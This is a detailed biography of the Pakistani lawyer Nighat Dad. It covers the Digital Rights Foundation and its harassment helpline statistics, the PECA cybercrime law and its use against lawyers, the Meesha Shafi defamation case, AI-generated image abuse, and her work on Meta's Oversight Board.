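# Nighat Dad: Career of a Pakistani Digital Rights Lawyer

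## Legal practice and the founding of the Digital Rights Foundation

Nighat Dad, born around 1981, is a Pakistani lawyer who founded and directs the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a Lahore non-profit that works on online harassment, privacy and free expression. She started its helpline for people harassed online. She also represents the singer Meesha Shafi in Pakistan's most prominent #MeToo case. Since 2020 she has served on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, and in 2023 the UN Secretary-General named her to his advisory body on artificial intelligence.

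### Training and early practice

Dad studied law at the University of the Punjab in Lahore. Some biographies list a master of laws from the university, but the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* lists only an LLB, the basic law qualification. She has practised since 2007, according to Global Voices' *Nighat Dad*, a conference speaker's profile, and she spent her first years on criminal and family cases.

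The biographies that mention a master's also say she helped draft an acid-crime law of 2010 and a domestic violence bill. This is plausible, since she was volunteering with women's rights organisations at the time, but it is unconfirmed. Her profiles at the Oversight Board, Global Voices and the free-expression network IFEX do not mention it, and she did not bring it up when IFEX asked her about law reform in 2015.

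Dad came to internet law through her clients. In an interview for The Diplomat's *Defending Digital Freedoms in Pakistan*, she said that women who had suffered online crimes began asking her for legal advice, and she could find no statute to help them. Pakistan's only cybercrime law was a 2007 ordinance, a decree that expires unless parliament turns it into an act, and it had lapsed by 2009. Dad considered it draconian anyway. Women could still bring civil suits against their harassers, but many did not know that, or did not know that what had happened to them counted as harassment.

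Dad has also told the story in other ways. According to the Internet Society's *Digital abuse against women. Nighat's fight in Pakistan* (2016), someone blackmailed her, and she found that even a lawyer could get no relief from the courts. In a 2019 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Five Questions on #MeToo in Pakistan*, she told Meighan Stone that sexual harassment by an employer had led her into digital rights. The accounts differ on what prompted her, but they are compatible, and two of them involve the lack of the same law.

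In 2009 she also went to the United States on an international leadership programme, which, according to IFEX's profile, introduced her to women's rights and made her think about discrimination at home. Soon afterwards she and some colleagues began to research how Pakistani women used the internet. They found that many husbands and families forbade women to go online or even to own a mobile phone, and that companies were selling software that let relatives spy on women in the household. They also found constant threats on social media and reports of women killed over something they had done online. IFEX gives no sample size or percentages, so it is unclear how common each restriction was.

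Still, the findings largely explain the shape of the organisation that followed. A woman who expects her family to take away her phone if she reports a threat will not report it, to them or to the police. She needs advice she can get quietly, preferably before anything happens.

In 2011, Dad completed a certificate in internet governance from the Diplo Foundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats and officials. Most sources, including IFEX, Global Voices and the Internet Society, date the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) to 2012, but DRF's 2025 helpline report gives 2013. The most likely explanation is that DRF began work before it registered, but this is a guess without the registration date.

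### What the foundation does

People at first saw DRF as a luxury. They asked Dad why she spent time on digital rights when Pakistanis lacked fundamental rights offline. She told The Diplomat that the government's ban on YouTube, which began in 2012 and was still in force three years later, did much to change this view because it cut companies and organisations off from an audience of millions.

DRF began with training. Its staff run workshops on victims' legal options and on basic precautions such as privacy settings and regular password changes. They invite women to report blackmail and threats anonymously, and then assess whether legal action is possible. They also talk to male relatives. Dad told IFEX in 2015 that men, "even patriarchal ones", responded when trainers kept to safe communication and legal tools and used language that did not challenge cultural values. She presented this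 as a practical compromise, though it was a significant one for a feminist organisation.

DRF also trains institutions. In 2015 it was teaching call-centre staff at the Punjab Commission on the Status of Women, a provincial body, how to handle complaints of online harassment. At that point the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA), the police body then in charge of cybercrime, had reported only 170 cases of digital harassment against women in Punjab, a province of roughly 100 million people. Dad believed the true figure was higher, which is very likely given what her research had found about why women stayed silent.

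The rest of DRF's work is research, lobbying and legal aid. DRF worked with the Senate's human rights committee on a resolution about state surveillance, asking how much public money was spent on the technology and for what purpose. It has remained interested in the subject, and the Internet Governance Forum's more recent profile, *Nighat Dad*, credits it with pioneering work on spyware accountability in South Asia, meaning efforts to hold governments and vendors accountable for software that secretly reads a person's phone.

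Hamara Internet ("Our Internet") is the best documented of the early programmes. A foundation gave the seed money, and in 2015 Dad applied for a grant from the Internet Society, a global non-profit that promotes internet access, from a fund that pays up to $30,000 per project. The plan included awareness sessions in colleges and universities, a national conference in Islamabad on women's digital rights, manuals in English and Urdu, and digital security training for more than 300 young women. One workshop took place in Muzaffargarh, in southern Punjab, far from the big cities. The Internet Society also wrote that DRF had taught "thousands" of women since 2012, without giving a count. Both figures measure only attendance, and nobody seems to have tested whether the women who attended suffered less harassment afterwards or stayed online longer.

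Early on, DRF received threatening phone calls after the schoolgirl activist Malala Yousafzai attended one of its workshops, and conservatives accused it of following a "Western agenda". In 2015 a man on a motorcycle approached Dad after she had met a Norwegian colleague, told her he had orders to follow her, and asked whom she had met and why. She told IFEX that she sometimes played down her international connections for this reason.

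### The cybercrime law

By 2015 Dad was campaigning against the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Bill, which Pakistan was about to pass, even though the lack of such a law had brought her into the field. The bill created offences for hacking, online harassment and many other acts, and it let the telecoms regulator block content on broad grounds, including the glory of Islam, national security and morality.

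Dad argued that the language was vague enough for the authorities to interpret as they liked. She said the provision on crimes against women could also be used to curb free expression, calling it "a double-edged sword." She had told IFEX that she was no longer convinced of the benefits of cybercrime legislation at all, because activists could recommend whatever they wished but the state would still write the text.

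Early in 2015, the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) celebrated a halt in parliament's progress on the bill that became the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (PECA). Dad then joined the working group that advised a parliamentary subcommittee on the text, but the National Assembly's IT committee passed a version without civil society's recommendations. DRF turned to lobbying senators, and Dad believed most of them would resist the bill. The Senate passed an amended version in July 2016, and the National Assembly followed in August.

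The blocking power remained, as did section 20, a criminal defamation clause that carries up to three years in prison and a fine of one million rupees. Sadaf Khan, a co-founder of the Islamabad group Media Matters for Democracy, had lobbied to remove that clause. She later told TIME that she and other activists were told it would protect women. Human Rights Watch had called an early draft "a clear and present danger to human rights."

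Women did use the law, which gives weight to the government's argument. Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site, reported FIA figures showing that the agency took action on 70 per cent of women's complaints about harassment on social media. More than 60 per cent of all women's complaints concerned sexual harassment through Facebook accounts, and many of the complainants were students whose photographs someone had put on a fake profile. Women with similar complaints had come to Dad's office before 2012 and left without a remedy. However, "action" can mean anything from an inquiry to a trial, and the figures do not include convictions.

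In January 2025 parliament amended the act. A new section, 26-A, set a prison term of up to three years for spreading information that a person knows or has reason to believe is false and that is likely to cause fear, panic or unrest. The amendments also provided for a social media regulator with power to order removals, and for the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), which took over cybercrime cases from the FIA. Journalists saw themselves as the target. Global Voices' *Criminalized and silenced* (2025) recorded that the Pakistan Federal Union of Journalists protested in February 2025 under the slogan "We reject the black law". The NCCIA has since registered cases against politicians too. The News reported two against Shandana Gulzar, and said the Islamabad High Court had barred her arrest in them.

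The act has now been used to prosecute two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari-Hazir and Hadi Ali Chattha. Mazari-Hazir has represented victims of sexual violence, people accused of blasphemy and the families of people who disappeared. In January 2026 an Islamabad court convicted both lawyers over social media posts that the prosecution called "anti-state". According to the appeal petitions, as reported by the Pakistani news outlet Nukta, the sentences were ten years and a fine of 30 million rupees for cyber terrorism, five years and 5 million for glorifying an offence, and two years and 1 million for false information under the new section 26-A.

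On 17 September 2026 the Supreme Court suspended the sentences and granted bail. Within hours police rearrested both lawyers in a March 2025 case over a protest in Islamabad, having added an anti-terrorism charge to that case. Front Line Defenders' *Pakistan*, a joint statement by international rights groups, called this a way of prolonging detention in spite of the courts. The groups are advocates for the two lawyers, but five UN-mandated experts had raised their own concerns about the PECA trial, including reports that the court recorded prosecution evidence while the accused and their counsel were absent. None of the three convictions concerned protecting women from harassment. The longest sentence came under the cyber terrorism section, which was in the act from the start, so the 2025 amendments account for only a small part of the outcome.

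### The Shafi and Zafar litigation

On 19 April 2018 Meesha Shafi, a singer and actor, wrote on Twitter that a colleague, the singer and actor Ali Zafar, had sexually harassed her more than once. Zafar denied it the same day and said he would go to court. Within a week Dad was speaking to the press as one of Shafi's lawyers. She told Mahwash Ajaz (2018), in *Meesha's lawyer confirms legal notice from Ali Zafar*, that there were no precedents for such a case involving people in the media, and that this one could be "a defining moment" for the law on sexual harassment.

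The team defended Shafi against Zafar's defamation claim and filed a workplace harassment complaint. Dad later told Stone that they filed the complaint because they had decided to use the existing laws and find the gaps in them. They found one when Punjab's ombudsperson for workplace harassment rejected the complaint because the 2010 act covered only employees and employers, and neither singer employed the other. (Newsweek Pakistan's *Why Meesha Shafi's appeal against the dismissal of her sexual harassment case* dates the rejection to 3 May 2018; other reporting puts it in July.) The provincial governor and the Lahore High Court agreed with the ombudsperson. Shafi appealed to the Supreme Court in 2019, and it agreed to hear the case in January 2021. No court or ombudsperson has yet ruled on the merits of the harassment complaint.

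Other women began contacting Dad, some of them facing defamation suits of their own. She recruited lawyers around the country and started a portal, Ab Aur Nahin ("No More"), that connects people who report harassment with a lawyer in their city. By 2019 it had fifty lawyers working for free, and they had won a harassment case and a defamation case for a woman from a rural area. The lawyers were asking for training and templates, and court costs remained a problem even when the lawyer was free.

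Zafar had meanwhile complained to the FIA. In September 2020, Shafi and eight others who had made or repeated allegations against him faced charges under section 20 of PECA, which officials had defended as a protection for women. Dad told TIME that survivors would not come forward if the accused could "weaponize defamation laws to silence them". Ambreen Qureshi, one of Zafar's lawyers, denied any intent to intimidate and said the accusers had been given a chance to substantiate their claims to investigators. The FIA's head of cybercrime operations asked what the agency should do if someone makes an accusation without evidence.

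Shafi and five others asked the Lahore High Court to quash the case and strike down section 20. They argued that the penal code already punished defamation and that the section gave investigators unrestricted power to choose whom to prosecute. The court dismissed their petition with costs in March 2022, according to Dawn's *Plea of Meesha, others in cyber crime case dismissed* (2022). The Express Tribune's *Meesha's plea seeking quashment of FIR dismissed* (2022) reported that the court reasoned that section 20 promotes the right to dignity in Article 14 of the constitution.

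A few weeks later, the Islamabad High Court took nearly the opposite view. The government had issued an ordinance that raised the maximum sentence for online defamation from three years to five and made the offence non-bailable. Digital Rights Monitor reported that the court struck down the ordinance and part of the wording of section 20, and quashed cases that the FIA had brought under the section. The FIA appealed. The status of the criminal case against Shafi is unclear, according to ThePrint's *Ali Zafar wins defamation case on #MeToo allegations* (2026).

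The civil suit took eight years, 283 hearings and nine judges, according to Rana Yasif's *District court issues detailed order on Ali Zafar's defamation suit* (2026). From January 2019, a gag order stopped Shafi from repeating her allegations. On 31 March 2026 the trial court, a sessions court in Lahore, ruled for Zafar. According to Dawn's *Defamation case* (2026), it held that her post and a later interview contained allegations "which have not been proved to be true or made for public good", awarded him five million rupees in general damages and permanently barred her from repeating the allegations. Zafar had asked for one billion rupees. The court rejected his claim for special damages, which require proof of specific losses, for lack of reliable evidence.

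*Meesha Shafi ordered to pay Rs5m to Ali Zafar for defaming him* (Yasal Munim, 2026) describes the 159-page judgment in detail. The judge held that an accusation of sexual harassment is defamatory in itself, so the law presumes damage to reputation. He also ruled that someone who airs a serious allegation on social media before going to a proper legal forum is not protected by Article 4 of the constitution, which guarantees treatment in accordance with law. The pending harassment complaint did not bar the suit. The judge found too little independent evidence for any of the three incidents Shafi had described. Her counsel had pointed to her consistency under long cross-examination, while Zafar's counsel had argued that false claims had seriously damaged Zafar's reputation.

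In her appeal, summarised in Dawn Images' *Meesha Shafi challenges court order to pay Rs5m to Ali Zafar* (2026), Shafi mainly argues that Pakistan's Defamation Ordinance of 2002 requires the claimant to show that the statement was false, and that a court cannot infer this from her failure to prove it true. Much harassment happens without witnesses, so the party with the burden of proof will often lose. She also claims qualified privilege, a defence for statements made in good faith in pursuit of a legal right, which fits her formal complaint more easily than a tweet. And she says the judge relied on stereotypes about how victims behave, particularly in counting her continued contact with Zafar against her.

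As Shafi's lawyer, Dad announced the grounds of appeal and told ThePrint that the trial court had misread evidence and overlooked the case pending in the Supreme Court. Court reporters name Saqib Jilani as the advocate who argued before both the sessions court and the High Court in 2026.

On 4 May 2026 two judges of the Lahore High Court suspended the damages award while they consider the appeal, on condition that Shafi deposit half the sum in cash and give a surety bond for the rest. They left the ban on repeating the allegations in force, Dawn's *LHC suspends defamation case verdict against Meesha Shafi* (2026) reported. In September she asked to deposit the whole amount in cash, and the court asked the other side to reply. It had set no date for the main appeal, according to The Lahore Times' *LHC Issues Notices on Meesha Shafi's Plea to Deposit Rs5 Million* (2026). Shafi's own defamation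 suit against Zafar, for two billion rupees, was still undecided when the trial court ruled against her.

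## The helpline for people harassed online

Most people who ask DRF for help need something faster than a lawsuit. Since 1 December 2016, they have been able to call a free helpline about blackmail, threats, fake profiles or stolen accounts. DRF calls the helpline its flagship service and gets most of its figures on online abuse from these calls.

### Origin, funding and the new name

The idea for the helpline came from Hamara Internet, DRF's training programme. Dad told Dawn (2016) that she and her colleagues had travelled across Pakistan talking to girls at universities. Many participants in the trainings were already suffering abuse and kept asking for help, according to Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit (2026), in *Annual Report Digital Security Helpline*. Lessons on passwords do little for someone who is already being blackmailed. The killing of Qandeel Baloch, a social media celebrity, by her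 brother in July 2016 drew worldwide attention to the link between online abuse and offline violence. DRF opened the helpline less than five months later. The first team included a psychologist, a digital security expert and a lawyer, and worked nine to five on weekdays, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Cyber Harassment Helpline* (2017).

The Netherlands supported the launch after giving Dad its Human Rights Tulip award, The Truth International reported. Later funding is harder to trace. Cases rose by 189 per cent in March and April 2020, during the first lockdown, compared with January and February. Dad said that UN Women Pakistan and other supporters were helping DRF to keep the lines open around the clock, according to The News' *DRF helpline releases annual stats*. The annual report for 2025 lists the hours as nine to five, five days a week, although DRF's newsletters list seven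 days. The report contains no budget, so outsiders cannot work out the cost per case. In *Digital Threats Against At-Risk Communities in Pakistan*, DRF's programmes lead, Anam Baloch (2026), asks the international community for long-term funding for helplines, which suggests that DRF's own funding is not secure.

DRF renamed the helpline the Digital Security Helpline in April 2025 and relaunched it that November. Dad said at the relaunch event that it was "no longer just a service for online harassment or violence". DRF wanted it to handle more complex attacks as well, particularly on journalists, human rights defenders and civil society groups. Callers were already bringing it a wider range of problems in 2019, when 855 of the 2,023 complaints concerned hacked WhatsApp accounts or phishing, in which a scammer tricks someone into giving up a password or code.

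### How a complaint proceeds

Sarwar and colleagues include an anonymous account by a 41-year-old divorced woman in Lahore who went through most of the stages. Her former partner posted her photographs on TikTok with inappropriate songs and defamatory captions. He put her phone number on fake profiles, and strangers began calling her. He threatened to ruin her reputation unless she married him. She begged him to stop and did not know where to go for help. She told her brother that she wanted to end her life, and he contacted the helpline for her because she was too afraid to speak.

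In 2025, someone other than the victim contacted the helpline in 491 of the 3,012 cases. Nine in ten complaints arrive by phone. Most of the others come by email or social media chat, which suit people who live abroad or have no privacy at home.

Staff collect personal details only when a case requires them, and do not share them with third parties. Most of the women who call do not want their families involved. This confidentiality makes results harder to measure, because staff often cannot contact a caller again unless she has authorised it.

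The first practical step is to limit the damage. Staff help callers recover their accounts, reset passwords and turn on two-factor authentication, which adds a second step to the login. They also explain how to preserve evidence. Software plays a small part. Baloch examined 97 cases from May 2024 to December 2025 that involved only digital security. Staff recommended Malwarebytes, a program that scans a device for malicious software, 75 times, and other tools only five times. She says this is because people in a crisis need something quick and simple that will run on a cheap phone with a poor connection.

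The helpline also offers counselling, but the chart of services for 2025 appears to record it in only 19 of 3,012 cases, compared with 2,526 for legal guidance. Callers may still get a good deal of emotional support from the person who answers. The woman in Lahore said the team made her feel comfortable and gave her time to explain everything. Providing this support is hard on the staff. One analyst with about five years' experience strongly agreed that difficult cases affected her, and disagreed that she found moments of recovery afterwards.

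If the abuse is on a public page, the victim can report it through the platform's form. DRF can also report it as a trusted partner, an outside organisation with a dedicated channel to the company. Staff use that channel when the form is unavailable, has failed or has produced a vague answer. They can explain context that a moderator may not see. In Pakistan, for example, a photograph without nudity can destroy a woman's reputation if it is posted with a suggestive caption or song. Baloch adds that much harassment relies on coded language, local slang and religious or political insinuation, which human and automated moderators tend to miss.

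DRF made 221 of these reports in 2025, including 133 to Meta's platforms. WhatsApp resolved all of its reports in an average of 1.5 days, and TikTok resolved most of its reports in an average of 1.6. Facebook averaged 5.4 days and Instagram 6.1, but the median for both was three days, so a minority of slow cases raised the averages. Some reports took 28 to 90 days, or longer. YouTube usually replied within three days but rejected a high proportion of the reports, typically with a standard message that the content did not violate its rules. DRF disputes many of those decisions, and these figures reflect only its account.

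The 221 reports amount to about one for every twelve harassment cases. The number is probably low in large part because WhatsApp accounted for 34 per cent of all cases in 2025, and a threat in a private message leaves no public post to take down. Messages that disappear after one viewing also make it hard to keep evidence. Trusted-partner reporting depends on the companies' willingness to maintain it, and Sarwar and colleagues warn that suddenly removing such channels delays the response to urgent cases.

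In 2025, staff referred 79 per cent of the 2,586 harassment cases to the NCCIA, the state's cybercrime agency. They gave the woman in Lahore step-by-step guidance on filing a complaint and supported her through the procedure. The agency registered her case, but her former partner kept posting pictures from other accounts. Platforms addressed the harmful posts only after repeated follow-ups. She said that faster action by the platforms and clearer legal guidance at the start would have reduced her trauma. She lived in a city with an NCCIA office and had a brother who supported her, but many callers have neither.

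The NCCIA has an online portal, but according to DRF, complaints filed there often get no response, and complainants who do hear back usually have to visit an office to verify the complaint. The agency has offices in only 15 cities. Some people have travelled from another city for an appointment and then been unable to see the investigator.

DRF's lawyers give further help to a small number of people. In 2025 they took 143 calls, assisted 68 people and made 30 visits to courts and NCCIA offices. Digital Rights Foundation's *Rise in Cases Involving Minors Flags Urgent Child Online Safety Crisis* (2026), the press release for the annual report, described the 143 calls as 143 "cases". Even if all 68 people were among those staff referred to the NCCIA, they made up only about one in thirty of the people referred. Others may have found a free lawyer through Ab Aur Nahin, the portal Dad started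 after taking on the Shafi case. The annual report does not give the number of referrals that led to an investigation, a charge or a conviction, which is the biggest gap in DRF's account of what the helpline achieves.

### The caseload

Dawn reported that the helpline received 513 complaints in its first four months. It received 2,023 in 2019. Dawn's *Report notes use of AI for violence against women* (2024) put the 2023 figure at 2,473. Complaints rose to 3,171 in 2024, then fell by 5 per cent to 3,012 in 2025, bringing the total since launch to 23,032.

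Complaints to the helpline have not risen steadily. The News reported that 2019 accounted for 45 per cent of complaints in the first three years, which implies about 4,500 complaints by the end of 2019. Subtracting those and the complaints made after 2022 from the total leaves nearly 10,000 for 2020 to 2022, an average of about 3,300 a year, which is more than in 2025.

ProPakistani's *Pakistan's Online Harassment Problem Is Getting Worse* nevertheless reported a large increase, from 2,029 cases in 2024 to 3,012 in 2025. Both figures come from Baloch's report, but her data begin in May 2024, so the first appears to cover only eight months. On that basis, complaints averaged 254 a month in 2024 and 251 in 2025. The mistake was easy to make because Baloch's summary gives the two figures together without warning about the difference in periods.

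There may have been a real increase since. The helpline received 370 complaints in April 2026, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *April 2026* (2026). However, DRF published its annual report in the middle of that month, and press coverage could have brought in callers who had not heard of the service.

Women made 1,709 of the complaints in 2025, men made 1,279, trans women made 22, and a trans man and a non-binary person made one each. Financial fraud was the most common problem, and men made 469 of the 672 complaints about it. Women and trans women made 260 of the 293 complaints about sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. They also reported most of the threats, and former husbands or partners were responsible for 253 cases.

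Complaints involving children rose from 124 in 2024 to 159 in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 115 concerned girls and 44 boys. In one case, an eight-year-old girl mistakenly shared family photographs with a stranger online, who made a fake profile in her name and tried to coerce her into sending intimate images. DRF called the rise an urgent child safety crisis. The cases are serious, but an increase of 35 is weak evidence of a national trend. Staff did not record an age in 229 cases, more than the number known to involve children. The helpline also took part in safety sessions that DRF ran that year for 2,857 pupils in Lahore schools, and some of those pupils may have called afterwards.

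### How far to trust the figures

DRF staff compiled the annual report and Dad helped to edit it. The figures cover only people who contacted the helpline, so they cannot show how common online abuse is in Pakistan. A rise in complaints could mean more abuse, better publicity or less faith in the police, while a fall could mean that people have given up on complaining.

The callers also do not represent the population as a whole. Three-quarters of them learned of the helpline through social media, but an industry survey that DRF cites found that only 45 per cent of Pakistani women used mobile internet in 2024. Punjab has a little over half of Pakistan's people but accounted for 69.5 per cent of complaints, including 846 from Lahore. Balochistan accounted for 3 per cent. DRF has warned against taking the low number of complaints from minorities as a sign that they suffer little abuse. Women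 whose families kept them off the internet or away from phones, like those Dad found in her early research, would have the most trouble reaching the helpline.

DRF's labels can mislead too. DRF classed all but 426 of its 3,012 cases in 2025 as cyber harassment, so that category must include a good deal of ordinary fraud and hacking. Digital Rights Foundation's *Over 20,000 cases of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence (TFGBV)* (2025) uses an even broader label, because its title counts every complaint since launch as gender-based violence, which does not describe a case where a man loses money to a scammer.

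The figures on access to the police contain an error. Sarwar and colleagues state that only 51 per cent of harassment cases came from cities with an NCCIA office, and DRF made this a main point in its press release. But their table of cities puts 1,942 of all 3,012 cases in such places. Even if all 426 non-harassment cases came from those cities, 1,516 of the 2,586 harassment cases would remain, which is 59 per cent, and the true share is probably higher. The previous year's release had a similar problem. It gave the share as "36% (619)" of 2,741 cases, although 619 is about 23 per cent. DRF's argument still holds, since 892 complaints in 2025 came from cities without an office, but the gap in access is smaller than DRF has said.

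The evidence on whether the helpline works comes mainly from a survey of 39 users. Of these, 37 said the digital help had reduced the risk they faced, and 24 said they got a first response within minutes. All 39 were satisfied with the information. However, DRF chose whom to ask and acknowledges that the sample is small. The sample also differs greatly from the caseload. Ten of the 39 were journalists, who made up about 3 per cent of all complainants, and only 15 had used the phone line. Journalists are more likely to know DRF already, and they may get more attention. The survey is good evidence that some people found the service valuable, but it can't be used to work out a success rate for a typical caller.

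There seems to be no independent evaluation of the helpline. IFEX pointed readers to a six-month evaluation from July 2017, but DRF wrote it. Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, nominated the helpline for an award in 2018 and praised it as innovative and practical. It would be useful to ask a random sample of consenting callers, some months after their calls, whether the abuse had stopped. DRF could do this without naming anyone.

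The helpline has helped DRF's lobbying. Dad told IFEX that DRF could now support its claims about harassment with "concrete figures and experiences". When she disputed the FIA's figure for Punjab in 2015, she had no count of her own.

### AI-generated abuse and the Emerging Threats Lab

Blackmailers who used images once needed a real intimate picture, or at least some skill at editing photographs. Generative AI lets a harasser make a sexual image from an ordinary photograph, so a woman who has never shared anything intimate can still become a target. DRF's annual report for 2023 described the use of such material against women in public life around the February 2024 general election.

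The helpline recorded 32 cases of AI-generated or deepfake material in 2025, about 1 per cent of the total and fewer than in 2024. Women and trans women reported 30 of them. The count is probably too low, because some victims may not know that software made a picture. Even so, most image abuse reported to DRF does not involve AI. The helpline received 361 complaints about other misuse or editing of images and 150 about real intimate images.

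Dad has described the danger much more strongly. In the April 2026 press release, she said that "AI is scaling harm at speed" and cited two figures, neither of which does much to support the claim. The first was that nearly one in four women globally had experienced AI-enabled abuse. According to the annual report, that number comes from a UN Women study of women in public life, who receive far more abuse than most women do. The second was the rise in cases involving children, but DRF has not said how many of those cases involved AI.

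DRF's research outside the helpline supports her better. During the floods of September 2025, its researchers found sexualised AI images of women as distressed flood victims. In 2026 they studied the case of Muntaha Zahra, a seven-year-old girl from Sargodha in Punjab. More than 20 TikTok accounts were each posting four or five fabricated videos a day about her, and some of the videos recreated what had happened, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *October 2026* (2026). Abuse like this may never lead to a complaint, because the person in the video is dead or does not exist. This could explain why DRF's researchers see more AI-generated abuse while its helpline receives fewer reports of it.

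The Emerging Threats Lab is partly a response to that gap. DRF launched it with the renamed helpline on 25 November 2025 and describes it as the first in South Asia. According to Digital Rights Foundation's *November 2025* (2025), the lab is meant to monitor, analyse and respond to new digital threats, while the helpline continues to support individuals. The lab also covers sophisticated attacks on journalists and activists. This would be considerably more advanced than the helpline's usual technical work, since an ordinary malware scan is unlikely to find the spyware that governments buy. The annual report for 2025 says that the lab is still developing and gives no count of its cases, so it is too early to judge the lab's work.

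Dad also wants to use AI in the helpline. In her introduction to the annual report, she wrote that DRF should explore how it could improve the early detection of threats and the help that victims receive. A year earlier, she had warned technology companies and governments against using automation to save money, saying that "cultural nuance, emotional intelligence, and lived experience cannot be programmed". These positions are compatible if software sorts complaints or spots patterns while people continue to answer the phone. DRF's staff practised building custom versions of ChatGPT in November 2025, but the annual report describes no AI system in use on the helpline. Confidentiality would be an obstacle, because staff who pasted a complaint into a commercial chatbot would be giving the caller's details to a third party.

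## Membership of Meta's Oversight Board

On 6 May 2020, the day Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) published the list of the Oversight Board's first 20 members, Dad announced that she was one of them. As a member, she helps make decisions that the company has to carry out, whereas DRF can only ask it to take down a post. Dawn's *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content* (2020) reported that she joined because she believed in "the power, influence & independence this board will have" over decisions that matter for human rights, women's rights and freedom of expression. She said this before the Board had heard its first case.

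### How Facebook chose the first members

Facebook collected names of possible members from people who took part in a public consultation, and hired consultants and executive search firms to find more. In *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019), it promised to vet candidates for actual or perceived conflicts of interest. The company and the Board's co-chairs jointly chose the first members.

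The plan was to continue in this way until there were 40 members, after which the Board alone would choose new ones, according to Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020). The Board has stayed much smaller, with 20 members by its own count in July 2026, but it took over recruitment anyway. A committee of members now proposes candidates, and the whole Board votes on them. The trustees, whom Meta appoints and who oversee the Board's money, then appoint the new members.

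### How the Board decides a case

Someone who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can appeal to the Board within 15 days of exhausting the company's own appeals. Both the person who posted the content and a person who reported it can appeal, and Meta can refer cases it finds significant and difficult. A committee of Board members picks the few cases the Board will hear, favouring those that affect many users or raise important questions about Meta's rules.

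Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), staff assign each standard case to a panel of five. The draw is random, except that at least one panellist must come from the region the content mainly affects. The panel reads the user's statement and Meta's explanation, and it can consult outside experts. It can also ask Meta for more information, though the company may refuse on grounds including privacy and legal privilege. The panel deliberates in private, and nobody may abstain. Every member of the Board can then comment on the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing a case. Urgent cases take 30 days at most and skip the full Board's vote.

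The Board does not name the panellists, for their safety, and members must keep the deliberations confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether Dad sat on the panel in any case or how she voted, even when she praised the decision in public. Even in South Asian cases, the regional seat could go to the Board's Indian member, the law professor Sudhir Krishnaswamy, instead of Dad.

Meta must carry out the ruling on the post within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but must act on them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which affect far more people than a ruling on one post. These recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. Policy advisory opinions, which the Board writes when Meta asks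 for advice on a general question, are not binding either.

Messages on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram are outside the Board's remit. Much of the abuse reported to DRF's helpline happens on WhatsApp, so the Board cannot review it.

### "Shaheed" and sexual deepfakes

As a Board member, Dad has spoken about how Meta treats "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr" that is also common in Urdu. Meta removed posts that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. It told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, and in February 2023 it asked the Board whether it should keep removing these posts.

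The Board was finishing its answer when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. It delayed publication to study how people were using the word "shaheed" during the war in Gaza, and found that its recommendations were still valid, according to the Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*. On 26 March 2024, it told Meta to end the blanket ban. It accepted that extremists use "shaheed" to glorify killers, but the word has other meanings, and Meta was removing posts that did not praise anyone.

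Dad told Wasif Shakil (2024), in *Meta asked to end blanket ban of word 'shaheed'*, that Meta took severe action whenever someone used "shaheed" with a person's name, which was a problem for journalists who cover groups such as the Taliban or Hamas. She thought ending the blanket ban would make "a huge difference" for the media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, also welcomed the Board's opinion, but said it had mixed views on whether the Board produces lasting policy change. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would end the ban.

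The Board's advice on sexual deepfakes has had less effect. In April 2024 the Board took up two cases about explicit AI images of women in public life, one from India and one from the United States. A user had reported the Indian image on Instagram, but Meta automatically closed the report because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours. Meta removed the image only after the Board said it would examine the case. In the American case, Meta had removed the image from a Facebook group, and the person who posted it appealed.

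Kaylee Williams (2024) reported in *Meta Oversight Board Announces Plans to Rule on Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* that Dad had recently told Rolling Stone that blackmail with AI images and similar abuse had already led to honour killings and suicides in some parts of the world. Dad was describing the abuse in general and did not comment on the two cases. Her point explains why a response after two days, or a label saying the image is fake, may not help the woman in it. A relative who knows the picture is fake may still punish her for the shame of other people seeing it.

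In July 2024, the Oversight Board ruled in its *Multiple Case Decision* (2024) that both images had to be removed, overturning Meta's original decision in the Indian case and upholding the removal in the American one. It rejected labels as a remedy because the harm comes from people sharing and seeing the images. It also recommended that Meta treat the use of AI to make a sexual image as a sign that the person shown had not consented, and reword its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" more clearly.

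Meta responded in part in October 2025 by adding AI-generated images to its rule on intimate images shared without consent, but it still did not count the use of AI as a sign that consent was missing. It did not expect to replace the word "derogatory", and almost two years after the decision it was still working on a replacement for "photoshop".

Meta acted on the advice about "shaheed" but not on most of the advice about deepfakes, perhaps partly because the deepfake advice would require it to remove more posts and check more reports. Following the advice on "shaheed", which Meta had asked for, meant removing fewer posts. These are only two examples, though, and Meta has not given this as its reason.

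### The Board's record and its money

In 2026 the Oversight Board's website reported that the Board had made more than 250 recommendations, with 60 per cent implemented or in progress. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gave higher figures of more than 300 recommendations from 2020 to 2025, with about 75 per cent implemented. The two counts may use different dates or definitions. The Board's 60 per cent includes unfinished work, so by its count the share Meta has completed must be lower.

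Meta and the Board also disagree about what counts as implementation. After the October 2025 change, Meta considered one of the deepfake recommendations implemented, while the Board classed it as "reframed". An implementation percentage also gives equal weight to a new rule and a reworded help page.

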